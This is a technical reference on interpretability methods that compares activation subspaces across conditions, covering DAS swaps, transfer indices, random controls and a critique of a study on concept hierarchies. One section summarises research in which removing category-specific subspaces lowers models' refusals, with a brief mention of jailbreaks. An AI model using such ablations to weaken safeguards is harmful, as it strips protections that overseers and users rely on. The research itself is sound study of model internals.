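- **Use the other condition's subspace:** h_o + P_A(h_c − h_o), with h_o from condition B. If this works, the directions learned in A are also causally effective in B.

The third edit has two versions. In the first, both prompts come from B and only the subspace comes from A, which tests whether the information lies in the same subspace in both conditions. In the second, h_c also comes from A, which additionally tests whether the model encodes the information the same way within that subspace. The small models that learned addition in two artificial languages would probably pass the first test and fail the second, because they used a shared subspace for both languages but represented the same number along different directions in each.

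### Replacing a subspace and its complement

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small subspace carries the inferred task in Llama-3-8B. Each prompt had 12 examples of one relation, such as country to capital, followed by a query. A corrupted version had the same format and length but broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers.

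They computed the covariance between the layer-30 activations and the targets for 34 relations and kept enough singular vectors to account for 98% of the sum of its squared singular values. This gave a subspace of 73 dimensions out of 4,096. They then replaced parts of the activation for the corrupted prompt with the corresponding parts from the intact prompt. Accuracy on intact prompts was 66.0%.

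| Part replaced | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.0% | 0% |
| whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| remaining 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Replacing the subspace restored most of the lost accuracy, but five percentage points less than replacing the whole activation. Replacing the complement alone had no effect, but Tang and colleagues recovered those five points only when they replaced it together with the subspace. A score of 0% for the complement alone therefore doesn't mean that it has no influence on the model's output.

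They also tried to make the model answer according to a different relation. Replacing the component in the learned subspace succeeded 58.8% of the time. The success rate was 3.3% with a subspace of the same rank learned from an unrelated task, 2.3% with a random one and 2.5% with no edit. The effective directions were therefore specific to the task.

It is less clear that the subspace carries the task itself. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and both prompts ended with the same query, so the replaced component may have contained the answer "Paris" rather than the rule "give the capital". Taking the component from a prompt about a different country would distinguish these explanations. If the component carries the rule, the model should name the capital of the country in the edited prompt.

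### Using one condition's subspace in another

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether a subspace learned for one kind of context also works for another. They used contexts in which an object can differ from reality, such as beliefs, paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by editing activations, to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls which colour the model outputs for one kind of context. They then used the same subspace to edit activations on prompts about another kind.

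The subspaces changed the output as intended in every test prompt of the kind they were trained on, and in 79 to 92% of prompts of other kinds, depending on the model and random seed. Random eight-dimensional subspaces succeeded 28 to 38% of the time. Steele and colleagues combine these figures in a transfer index:

(success in the other condition − random success) / (success in the original condition − random success).

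This is the same idea as placing an overlap between its chance level and its ceiling. The researchers decided in advance that an index of 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. However, Qwen and Falcon3 fell below 0.7 on at least one of three seeds, so their results are better described as substantial transfer than as a clear pass.

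Cosine similarity did not predict which model would transfer best. Falcon3 had the highest average cosine between kinds of context (0.46, compared with 0.29 to 0.33 in the other two models) but the lowest transfer index. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the cosines were measured on directions computed from differences between mean activations, not on the trained subspaces.

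### Swapping sums between arithmetic tasks

In the arithmetic study, Feucht and colleagues tested for a shared code as well as a shared location. They compared questions about months, weekdays and hours with ordinary sums such as "6+8=". For each task, they trained separate DAS subspaces for the starting value, the number added and the answer on 3,584 pairs of prompts, and tested them on 512 more. The table gives the share of swaps at layer 18 that produced the intended output. The researchers swapped the two inputs just before the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately, and the answer just after it.

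| Task | Dimensions for the answer | Starting value | Number added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 8 | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 8 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 16 | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 16 | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping the inputs worked much less well after the MLP, as expected if the model has already combined the inputs by then. In ordinary addition, DAS could not cleanly separate the two inputs even before the MLP.

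The subspaces for different tasks also overlapped. Feucht and colleagues measured overlap as the average cosine of the principal angles and compared it with the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. For both the starting value and the number added, the overlap between tasks was well above this random level just before the layer-18 MLP. For the answer, it rose well above that level around layers 16 to 20.

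The random pairs all have rank 16, although the subspaces for months and weekdays have rank 8. This makes little difference, because the expected mean cosine is between about 0.04 and 0.06 for every combination of these ranks. A bigger problem is that the random pairs don't account for where DAS started. Each run began inside the principal components that explained at least 90% of the variance in its training prompts. If the tasks shared 100 such components, unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces within them would have a mean cosine of about 0.35.

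The swaps between tasks don't depend on that chance level. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer component from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February". At the best layer, these swaps worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's accuracy without any edit.

Swaps in the opposite direction revealed the intermediate sum. Moving the component from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14 or, unexpectedly, 114. If both forms are counted as correct, over 60% of swaps from month prompts gave the predicted number, and none gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. Even when the model had answered the original month question incorrectly, 63% of swaps produced the correct sum, which suggests that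 many errors occur when the model converts the sum to a month.

In these swaps, Feucht and colleagues replaced the component in the span of both tasks' subspaces, so the results don't show that either subspace is sufficient for the other task. Suppose the model stores every sum twice, along e1 and along e2, and later layers use e1 for months and e2 for addition. DAS would find the line along e1 for months and the line along e2 for addition, and their overlap would be 0. Replacing both components would still work in swaps from either task to the other, but replacing only the component along e2 in a question about months would do nothing. Repeating the swaps with each subspace alone would test this possibility.

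The result for weekdays also depends on how the researchers numbered the days. They counted Monday as 5 for the swaps because this matched the model's behaviour, but in the steering experiment below they counted Saturday as 0. As a result, 6 meant Tuesday in the swaps and Friday in the steering experiment. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays.

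### Steering with probes trained on addition

A stronger test uses directions learned from addition alone. For a chosen period T, Feucht and colleagues trained two linear probes on activations from addition prompts, one to predict sin(2πn/T) and the other cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum. The two outputs give n's position on a circle, which repeats every T numbers. With T = 10, for example, the position gives the last digit of n. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

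The researchers steered a question towards a new sum by changing the activation along the probe directions until the probes' outputs matched that sum. For example, steering "four months after March" towards 6 should give June instead of July. On average across prompts, the model assigned high probability to the intended answer in all four tasks, even though the probes had been trained only on addition.

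This shows that directions learned in one task can have causal effects in others, which the swaps with combined subspaces could not show. But the test was not fully independent of the other tasks, because the researchers chose each task's periods by how much the probes overlapped with its DAS subspace. They also made each circle ten times larger than in the original activation, and suggest that these directions alone may not fully override later computation. Results also varied between prompts, with steering mostly working for "seven months after January" but largely failing for "three months after January".

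Feucht and colleagues also traced the shared effect to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. They selected neurons whose output vectors had at least 40% of their length inside the DAS subspace for addition answers, compared with about 6% expected for a random vector. All but one of the neurons that met the same threshold for the other tasks were among these 28.

| Task | Unedited accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in that MLP set to zero |
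|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The figures for weekdays, months and hours cover additions of up to one full cycle. In every task, removing the 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the roughly 14,000 others. Together with the steering results, this difference makes a much stronger case for a shared mechanism than the overlap does alone.

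### Symmetric overlap, asymmetric effects

The overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, but editing one can have different effects from editing the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied this for refusal in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to generate 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They paired each request with one instruction to comply and another to refuse, subtracted the two activations, and derived a two-dimensional subspace for each category from the differences.

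They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured the change in the log-probability of "REFUSE" relative to "COMPLY", both for that category and for the others. The table gives the average size of this change over the last 12 layers, in natural-log units.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Effect on own category | Effect on other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
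|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Edits affected other categories 91 to 96% as much as they affected the edited category in all three models, although the overlap was 2.5 times higher in Llama than in Gemma. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues measured overlap and effects on different subspaces. Before computing overlap, they removed two directions associated with the general decision to refuse or comply, but the edits used subspaces that could still contain those directions. An edit could therefore affect every category through the general decision, even if the categories had little else in common.

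The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the deceptive subspace strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but removing the sexual or harmful subspace had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests. To explain this, Sharma and colleagues also use the angle between the edited category's subspace and the decision subspace, which is the span of the two removed directions. Unlike overlap, this angle can change when the two categories swap roles, because it depends on only the edited category.

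For example, let category A's subspace be the line along a = (1, 0) and B's the line along b = (0.8, 0.6), so the overlap is 0.64. Suppose the refusal score is three times the first coordinate minus four times the second, and typical activations are 10a for A and 10b for B. Removing a from B's activation takes away (8, 0) and lowers the score by 24. Removing b from A's activation takes away (6.4, 4.8) but leaves the score unchanged, because the score varies along a but not along b.

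The evidence that the angle explains the real asymmetries is mixed. In the smaller Llama and Gemma models, categories closer to the decision subspace tended to have larger effects on others. But the appendix on larger models reports stronger effects at larger angles in several of them, most clearly Llama-3.3-70B. It also states that strong effects mainly require high overlap and a small angle, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The angle is therefore a plausible explanation but not yet a reliable predictor.

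Overlap was also a weak predictor of the size of the effect. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B, so overlap accounted for at most 18% of the variation. When the researchers removed four decision directions instead of two, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.10 and −0.04. In the larger models, overlap and effects both rose in the middle and late layers, so a correlation that pools layers may partly reflect depth. Comparing pairs of categories within each layer would avoid this.

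Sharma and colleagues also tested the shared and unshared parts of two categories' subspaces separately. They found pairs of directions, one from each subspace, with a cosine of at least 0.5, averaged each pair, and removed the resulting directions. In separate runs, they removed what remained of each subspace. Removing the shared directions affected both categories, while removing the remainder often had more specific or asymmetric effects. This is a better test of whether overlap matters than a correlation across category pairs, because it edits the overlapping part directly.

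The same framework gave broadly similar results for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and sycophancy, although the effects varied in strength between model families.

### When an effective edit is misleading

An edit can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't normally use the edited subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when a subspace combines two unrelated directions. One differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other, which they call dormant, could change the output but has the same value in both prompts.

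Suppose the activations for two prompts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and later layers respond only to the second coordinate. Replacing the second activation with the first doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate is 0 in both. But suppose we replace only the second activation's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 with the first's. The difference between the activations is (4, 0), and its projection onto v is (2, 2), so the edited activation is (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2). The output changes, even though the second coordinate is normally 0 for both prompts.

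Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. A one-dimensional DAS subspace inside an MLP seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. The hidden neurons of an MLP are especially prone to this problem because many combinations of them have no effect on the MLP's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 14,000 neurons feed into 4,096 output coordinates, so at least 10,000 dimensions don't affect the output.

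Researchers disagree about whether this counts as an illusion. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) can also be described as both encoding the difference between the prompts, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is equivalent, but consider it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such cancelling pairs. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

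Replacing the whole activation is a useful check under either view. If replacing the whole activation has no effect but replacing only the subspace does, the subspace edit has created a state that neither prompt produces. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, the activations passed between layers, than inside an MLP. The subspaces in the in-context learning, arithmetic and refusal studies all come from the residual stream, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

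Dormant directions can also raise the overlap between unrelated conditions. Suppose the DAS subspaces for A and B are each a single direction that combines, in equal parts, a shared dormant direction and a separate direction that has no effect on the output. Their overlap is 0.25, far above chance in a large space. But if each condition's activations differ only along its own ineffective direction, intervening on A's subspace has no effect in B, because B's activations don't differ along that subspace.

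Low overlap also doesn't show that two directions have different effects. If later layers respond only to the sum of the first two coordinates, adding e1 or e2 has the same effect, although the lines along them have an overlap of 0.

The effect a test finds also depends on which output it measures. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time, but never changed the person chosen by the rule. A second subspace, trained to change the person, succeeded every time and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The mean cosine between the two subspaces was only 0.11. Someone who measured only the reported colour would have concluded that the first subspace completely controlled the object's colour, although the model did not use that subspace to apply the rule.

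### Choosing random controls for interventions

Random edits can change the output often, and how often can vary widely between draws. When Steele and colleagues added three random directions of equal length at one layer, the output changed to the alternative colour in 2% to 57% of prompts, depending on the draw. The direction under test, a difference between mean activations, caused this change in 48% of prompts. It could look highly effective or worse than random, depending on which draw served as the control.

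They used 20 random directions instead and tuned the strength of each in the same way as for the real direction. The random success rates ranged from 16% to 58%, with a mean of 40%, so the real direction's 48% was unremarkable. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when the real direction beats all of them. Stronger claims need more random directions, especially when a researcher tests many layers or pairs of conditions.

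The random subspaces should also change the activations by about as much as the real one. In the refusal study, the learned subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times larger than those of random subspaces. Some of this gap may arise because the learned edits remove more of the activation. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05% of an activation's squared length, while the learned planes favour directions in which the activations vary more. Covariance-matched subspaces would reduce the difference in how much is removed, and a researcher can also rescale the edits to equal length.

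### Combining overlap with transfer

In the table below, overlap is high or low relative to its chance level and same-condition ceiling. Transfer succeeds if the other condition's subspace has a clearly larger effect than random controls and comes close to the effect of the condition's own subspace. It fails if the condition's own subspace works but the other condition's doesn't.

| Overlap | Transfer | What the combination supports | Main alternative to check |
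|---|---|---|---|
| High | Succeeds | The conditions share causally effective directions. If values also transfer between conditions, they share a code. | Both edits use the same dormant pathway. |
| High | Fails | The shared directions are not enough to produce the effect, or the conditions use different codes within them. | The edit is too weak, or the overlap comes from directions that don't affect the output. |
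| Low | Succeeds | A small shared part is sufficient, or different directions have the same effect. | The edit is so large that many unrelated subspaces would also work. |
| Low | Fails | The conditions depend on different directions, at least at this layer and for this output. | Each estimate found a different copy of the same information. |

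## Checking a published claim that concept hierarchies lie in domain-specific subspaces

Sakata and colleagues learned separate linear maps for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and concluded that language models encode each hierarchy in a largely domain-specific subspace. They give two kinds of evidence. Edits built with one domain's map mostly fail in another domain, and the maps' right singular subspaces overlap less between domains than within them. The failed edits are real evidence for the claim, though they have other possible causes. The overlaps add little without a chance level and a same-condition ceiling. (Calculations and examples in this section without a named source are original to this reference.)

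### The design and the results within each domain

Each domain is a tree. For example, Osaka belongs to Japan, which belongs to Eastern Asia, which belongs to Asia. Lionel Messi belongs to "soccer player", which belongs to "athlete". The study covered four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) and kept only the items that a model placed correctly in a multiple-choice question.

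For every domain and depth, Sakata and colleagues averaged the network's derivatives over eight examples, then repeated this with five random draws of examples and averaged the results. They tested the maps on branches of the tree absent from the training examples. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

To move "Paris" from France to Germany, they made the edit at the last token of "Paris" in every layer. They counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France", even if another answer was more probable than both.

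The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of prompt. One is a multiple-choice question with five solved examples. The other is a list of short sentences, such as "Osaka is part of Japan", with the last one left unfinished.

| Domain | Decoding accuracy, multiple choice | Decoding accuracy, short sentences | Intervention success, multiple choice | Intervention success, short sentences |
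|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

With the multiple-choice prompt, these maps did better in every domain and on both measures than two simpler sources of directions, the average activation of a parent's children and a linear classifier. Decoding worked about as well in other models, but they were sometimes harder to edit. In Qwen3 14B, intervention success with the multiple-choice prompt was 0.58 for organisations but only 0.12 for organisms.

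### What happens when the maps change places

The domains have no parents in common, so a cross-domain test can't use the vector for Japan on a dolphin. Instead, it uses the map learned on places to compute concept vectors for the parents of animals:

v = mean of W_A†(o_B − b_A), scaled to length one

W_A and b_A are the matrix and constant learned in domain A, and o_B is the activation of a parent concept in domain B, such as "mammal". Every vector computed this way still lies in A's right singular subspace.

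Sakata and colleagues found that decoding accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs of domains. Intervention success was highest when the map came from the same domain and dropped sharply otherwise. For some pairs, the edits almost never worked. They give the values for individual pairs only in a figure.

This is better evidence for domain-specific directions than the overlaps are. The maps clearly work, since they succeed on held-out branches of their own domain. A map learned from Europe, the Americas and Oceania is useful for Asia and Africa but much less useful for editing animals. The near-zero success rates also suggest that the edits had little effect rather than scrambling the activation, because scrambling would often put the new parent ahead of the old one by chance.

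The decoding result needs more caution. Decoding can transfer even at low overlap, because two directions can give correlated scores on real activations. Guessing also works fairly well at the top of a tree, where there are few parents to choose from. If Asia and Africa were the only candidates, a guess would be right half the time. The study corrects for guessing in its results by depth, but its description of the cross-domain results doesn't mention a correction.

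A map for an unrelated relation, such as verbs to their past tenses, would be a useful control. The cross-domain decoder starts from the activations of B's own parents, so almost any map that preserves enough of a word's meaning might produce usable concept vectors. If the verb map decoded animals as well as the place map does, the transfer would not be evidence of a shared code for hierarchies.

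### The overlaps and their chance levels

Sakata and colleagues use the overlap defined here, with the same rank for every map in a model. They plot it for all four models and report that it consistently decreases across domains, but they give no individual values in the text. Neither the text nor the captions include a chance level or an overlap between two runs on the same condition, although the study's code repository may contain them. Kim and Lee did report the value for random subspaces alongside their similarities.

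The isotropic chance level is r/d, which a reader can calculate from the published settings. The last column of the table gives the expected overlap if two subspaces share exactly five directions and are otherwise random.

| Model | Dimension d | Rank r | Chance overlap | Overlap with five shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 128 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 160 | 0.039 | 0.068 |
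| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 192 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 256 | 0.050 | 0.068 |

The variance formula for random subspaces gives a standard deviation below 0.0005 for the chance overlap in all four models, so any overlap visibly above chance is far too high to come from uniformly random subspaces. But only a control such as the verb map can show whether the excess is specific to hierarchies.

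We should also expect overlap to decrease across domains, because a map's overlap with itself is 1 by definition and its overlap with any different map is lower. It is more useful to compare the cross-domain overlap with the same-condition ceiling.

### Five shared directions out of 160

For Llama 3.1 8B, the value of 0.068 in the table comes from

(5 + 155²/4,091)/160 = 0.068.

The five shared directions contribute 5 to the sum of squared cosines. The remaining 155 directions of each subspace lie at random in the other 4,091 dimensions and contribute 5.9 on average. Dividing the total by 160 gives an overlap of 0.068. This is about 87 standard deviations above chance, but on a colour scale from 0 to 1 it would look almost the same as the chance value of 0.039.

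The study's edits use differences between concept vectors, and the differences between n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions. After filtering for Llama 3.1 8B, the persons, organisations and organisms domains each have six top-level categories, so five dimensions are enough to contain every edit between those categories within a domain. Two domains could share all five dimensions, and a reader who looked only at the overlap would still conclude that they had almost nothing in common.

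The opposite error is to conclude from a high overlap that edits in one domain will affect the other. Suppose two 160-dimensional subspaces share 155 directions, and the other five directions of each are perpendicular to the other subspace. Their overlap is 155/160, or about 0.97. If each domain's concept differences lie in its five unshared directions, no edit along one domain's concept differences will move an activation along the other's.

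The problem is smaller at the lower levels. Each place in the location dataset has one of 168 countries as its parent, so the differences between the countries' concept vectors could span all 160 dimensions. At the step from subregions to continents there are only five parents, and the differences between their vectors span at most four dimensions.

A more informative comparison would use only the concept differences. Let D_A be an orthonormal basis for the five-dimensional span of one domain's differences. The share of that span inside the other domain's subspace is (1/5)‖V_BᵀD_A‖_F². The value expected by chance is 0.039, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. If the domains shared all five concept directions, the value would be 1. The overlap expected by chance between the two five-dimensional spans is only 0.001.

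### Noise from eight examples

Estimation error could explain much of the low overlap between domains. An overlap of 0.15, for example, is only 13% of the way from chance to a ceiling of 0.90, but 53% of the way to a ceiling of 0.25.

Averaging the overlaps over five draws gives a less variable result but doesn't remove this bias, because each overlap still compares maps from eight examples. It is better to average the five maps before computing the overlap. In the one-signal model used earlier, combining five independent draws would raise an overlap of 0.31 between two estimates to 0.83.

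The five draws could also provide the missing ceiling without new training, since they give ten pairs of maps for each domain and depth. But at the top of a tree, the draws share many examples. The United Nations scheme behind the location data divides Europe, the Americas and Oceania into 12 subregions, so any two sets of eight share at least four, which would make the ceiling too high. Splitting the 12 subregions into two groups of six would avoid this, but the researcher would also need to compute the overlap between domains from groups of six.

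Some domains probably have noisier maps than others. Llama 3.1 8B answered the filtering question correctly for 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. If it guessed evenly among five options whenever it didn't know the answer, about a third of the topics that passed did so by luck. A set of eight examples would then include, on average, two or three topics whose place in the hierarchy the model doesn't know.

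Noise is a less convincing explanation for the failed interventions, because scores within a domain were fairly stable between draws. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, decoding accuracy and intervention success each had a standard deviation of 0.03. The directions that matter for these within-domain interventions must therefore be fairly reproducible, even if many of the other 160 directions are not.

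### Why a transferred edit might fail

A cross-domain edit could fail even if both domains use the same input directions, because the test also depends on the output side of the map, the singular values and the constant b_A.

The pseudo-inverse magnifies errors along the weakest directions kept, and a map applied outside its own domain will usually have larger errors. Suppose the useful part of a concept vector has length 1, and the map also has 20 weak directions of strength 0.05. An error of 0.01 along each of the 20 matching output directions leaves 56% of the vector's squared length in the useful part, while an error of 0.1 leaves only 1.2%. With the larger error, after the vector is scaled to length 1, most of the edit would be along directions that have little effect on the output.

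Sakata and colleagues chose the rank for its average performance and did not tune it separately for transfer. If cross-domain edits worked much better at rank 20 than at rank 160, weak directions would explain at least part of the failure.

A mismatch in b_A could make an edit too short. It adds the same offset to every concept vector in the new domain, and scaling the vectors to length one then shrinks the differences between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are 1.41 apart. Adding (0, 0, 5) to both and rescaling gives (1, 0, 5)/5.1 and (0, 1, 5)/5.1, which are only 0.28 apart.

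The shorter edit points in the same direction as before. Decoding would not change, because the offset adds the same amount to both candidates' scores. A large enough offset would therefore produce the reported pattern, in which decoding transfers and intervention does not, even if the domains shared every relevant direction. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the length of the edits before applying them. They could also rescale all edits to the same length, or try several strengths in every pair of domains.

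The overlap is measured at one layer (layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B), but the intervention adds the same vector at every layer. Two domains could use the same directions at layer 12 and different ones later. Editing only layer 12 would make the overlap and intervention results comparable, although the edit might have a weaker effect even within a domain.

### The effect of the prompt

In the short-sentence prompts, locations use "is part of" and the other four domains use "is a", so the maps for locations could differ from the others because of the wording. This can't explain the main cross-domain results, which come from a multiple-choice format that uses the same instructions for every domain. But the solved examples and answer options in that format come from the domain being tested. An averaged derivative depends on the whole prompt, so it could reflect a list of countries or animal classes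 as well as the relation itself.

The prompt format also changes how easily an edit affects the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from multiple choice to short sentences raised average intervention success from 0.56 to 0.80, while decoding accuracy rose only from 0.75 to 0.79. An edit that fails in a multiple-choice question might therefore work in a short sentence. Sakata and colleagues report short-sentence results only within domains. Repeating the cross-domain test with short sentences on the four domains that use "is a" would remove the difference in wording and use the format in which edits work best.

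### Differences between depths

The subspaces may also be specific to depth in the hierarchy. 坂田, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), from the same group, also swapped maps between depths of the same tree in an earlier Japanese conference paper, *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念*. They studied Llama 3 8B in four domains, with rank 192. Within a domain, interventions usually worked best when the map came from the same depth, and swaps did worse at the lower levels. The subspaces also overlapped less between depths, especially between the lowest and highest levels.

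The map from cities to countries differs from the map from subregions to continents, although both concern places. 坂田 and colleagues conclude that the relevant subspaces depend on depth as well as domain. But any change in the examples and their possible parents might lower the overlap. A researcher could test this by splitting one level of one domain into unrelated groups, such as European and Asian cities, and learning a map for each. If those maps overlapped no more than the maps for cities and animals, "domain-specific" would be the wrong description of the subspaces.

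### A similar shape in different subspaces

Sakata and colleagues' main result is that the concept vectors form a similar shape in each domain, so they don't conclude that the domains have nothing in common. They treat each domain's vectors as a cloud of points, grow a ball around each point, and record the radii at which clusters merge and loops appear or disappear. The distance between two clouds measures how much their records differ when matched. It was typically 0.3 to 2.5 between two hierarchical domains, and around 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and a collection of nouns from ordinary text.

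Rotating a cloud of points doesn't change this record, so the clouds for two domains can have the same shape but lie in perpendicular subspaces. The result is therefore compatible with an overlap of 0.

However, the comparison with ordinary nouns uses two different kinds of vectors. The hierarchical clouds contain concept vectors of length one, each an average passed through a low-rank inverse, while the noun clouds contain activations taken directly from the model. Scaling every point in a cloud scales every recorded radius by the same factor, and the description of the method includes no rescaling of the nouns, so some of the gap could come from the length of the vectors. A fairer baseline would be concept vectors for a non-hierarchical relation, such as country to capital, computed in the same way.

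### Measurements that would decide between the explanations

The first three measurements in the table need only the maps and concept vectors the study already computed, or a few more of the same kind.

| Measurement | Result that supports domain-specific subspaces | Result that supports another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeated estimates of one domain and depth | far higher than the overlap between domains | about the same: noise causes the low overlap |
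| Share of one domain's concept differences inside another domain's subspace | close to that for an unrelated relation | close to 1: the overlap hides shared concept directions |
| Length of the edits within and between domains | similar | much shorter between domains: the edits are too weak |
| Cross-domain intervention at several ranks | fails at every rank | works at low rank: weak directions spoil the edit |
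| Cross-domain intervention with the same short-sentence prompt | still fails | works: the multiple-choice prompt hides the transfer |
| Maps for separate groups within one domain and depth | overlap much more than maps from different domains | overlap equally little: the difference is not specific to domains |

The most direct test would start with an edit that already works, the difference between two concept vectors for animals, computed with the map for animals. It would split this difference into the part inside the subspace for places and the part outside it, then apply each part separately to prompts about animals. Because the test doesn't use the map for places on animals, that map's singular values and constant can't distort the edit.

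If the part inside the subspace for places is enough to change the answer, that subspace contains directions that causally affect answers about animals, even if the overall overlap is low. If only the part outside changes the answer, the claim of separate subspaces is much better supported for that pair. The test should also be run in the opposite direction, because effects between two subspaces can be asymmetric, as Sharma and colleagues found for refusals.

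As a control, the researcher should split the same edit using random 160-dimensional subspaces and the verb subspace. A random subspace keeps about 3.9% of the edit's squared length, or about a fifth of its length. The researcher should compare the parts at their natural lengths and again after scaling them to the full edit's length, because a short edit can fail simply because it is weak, and a rescaled one can succeed by disrupting the model.
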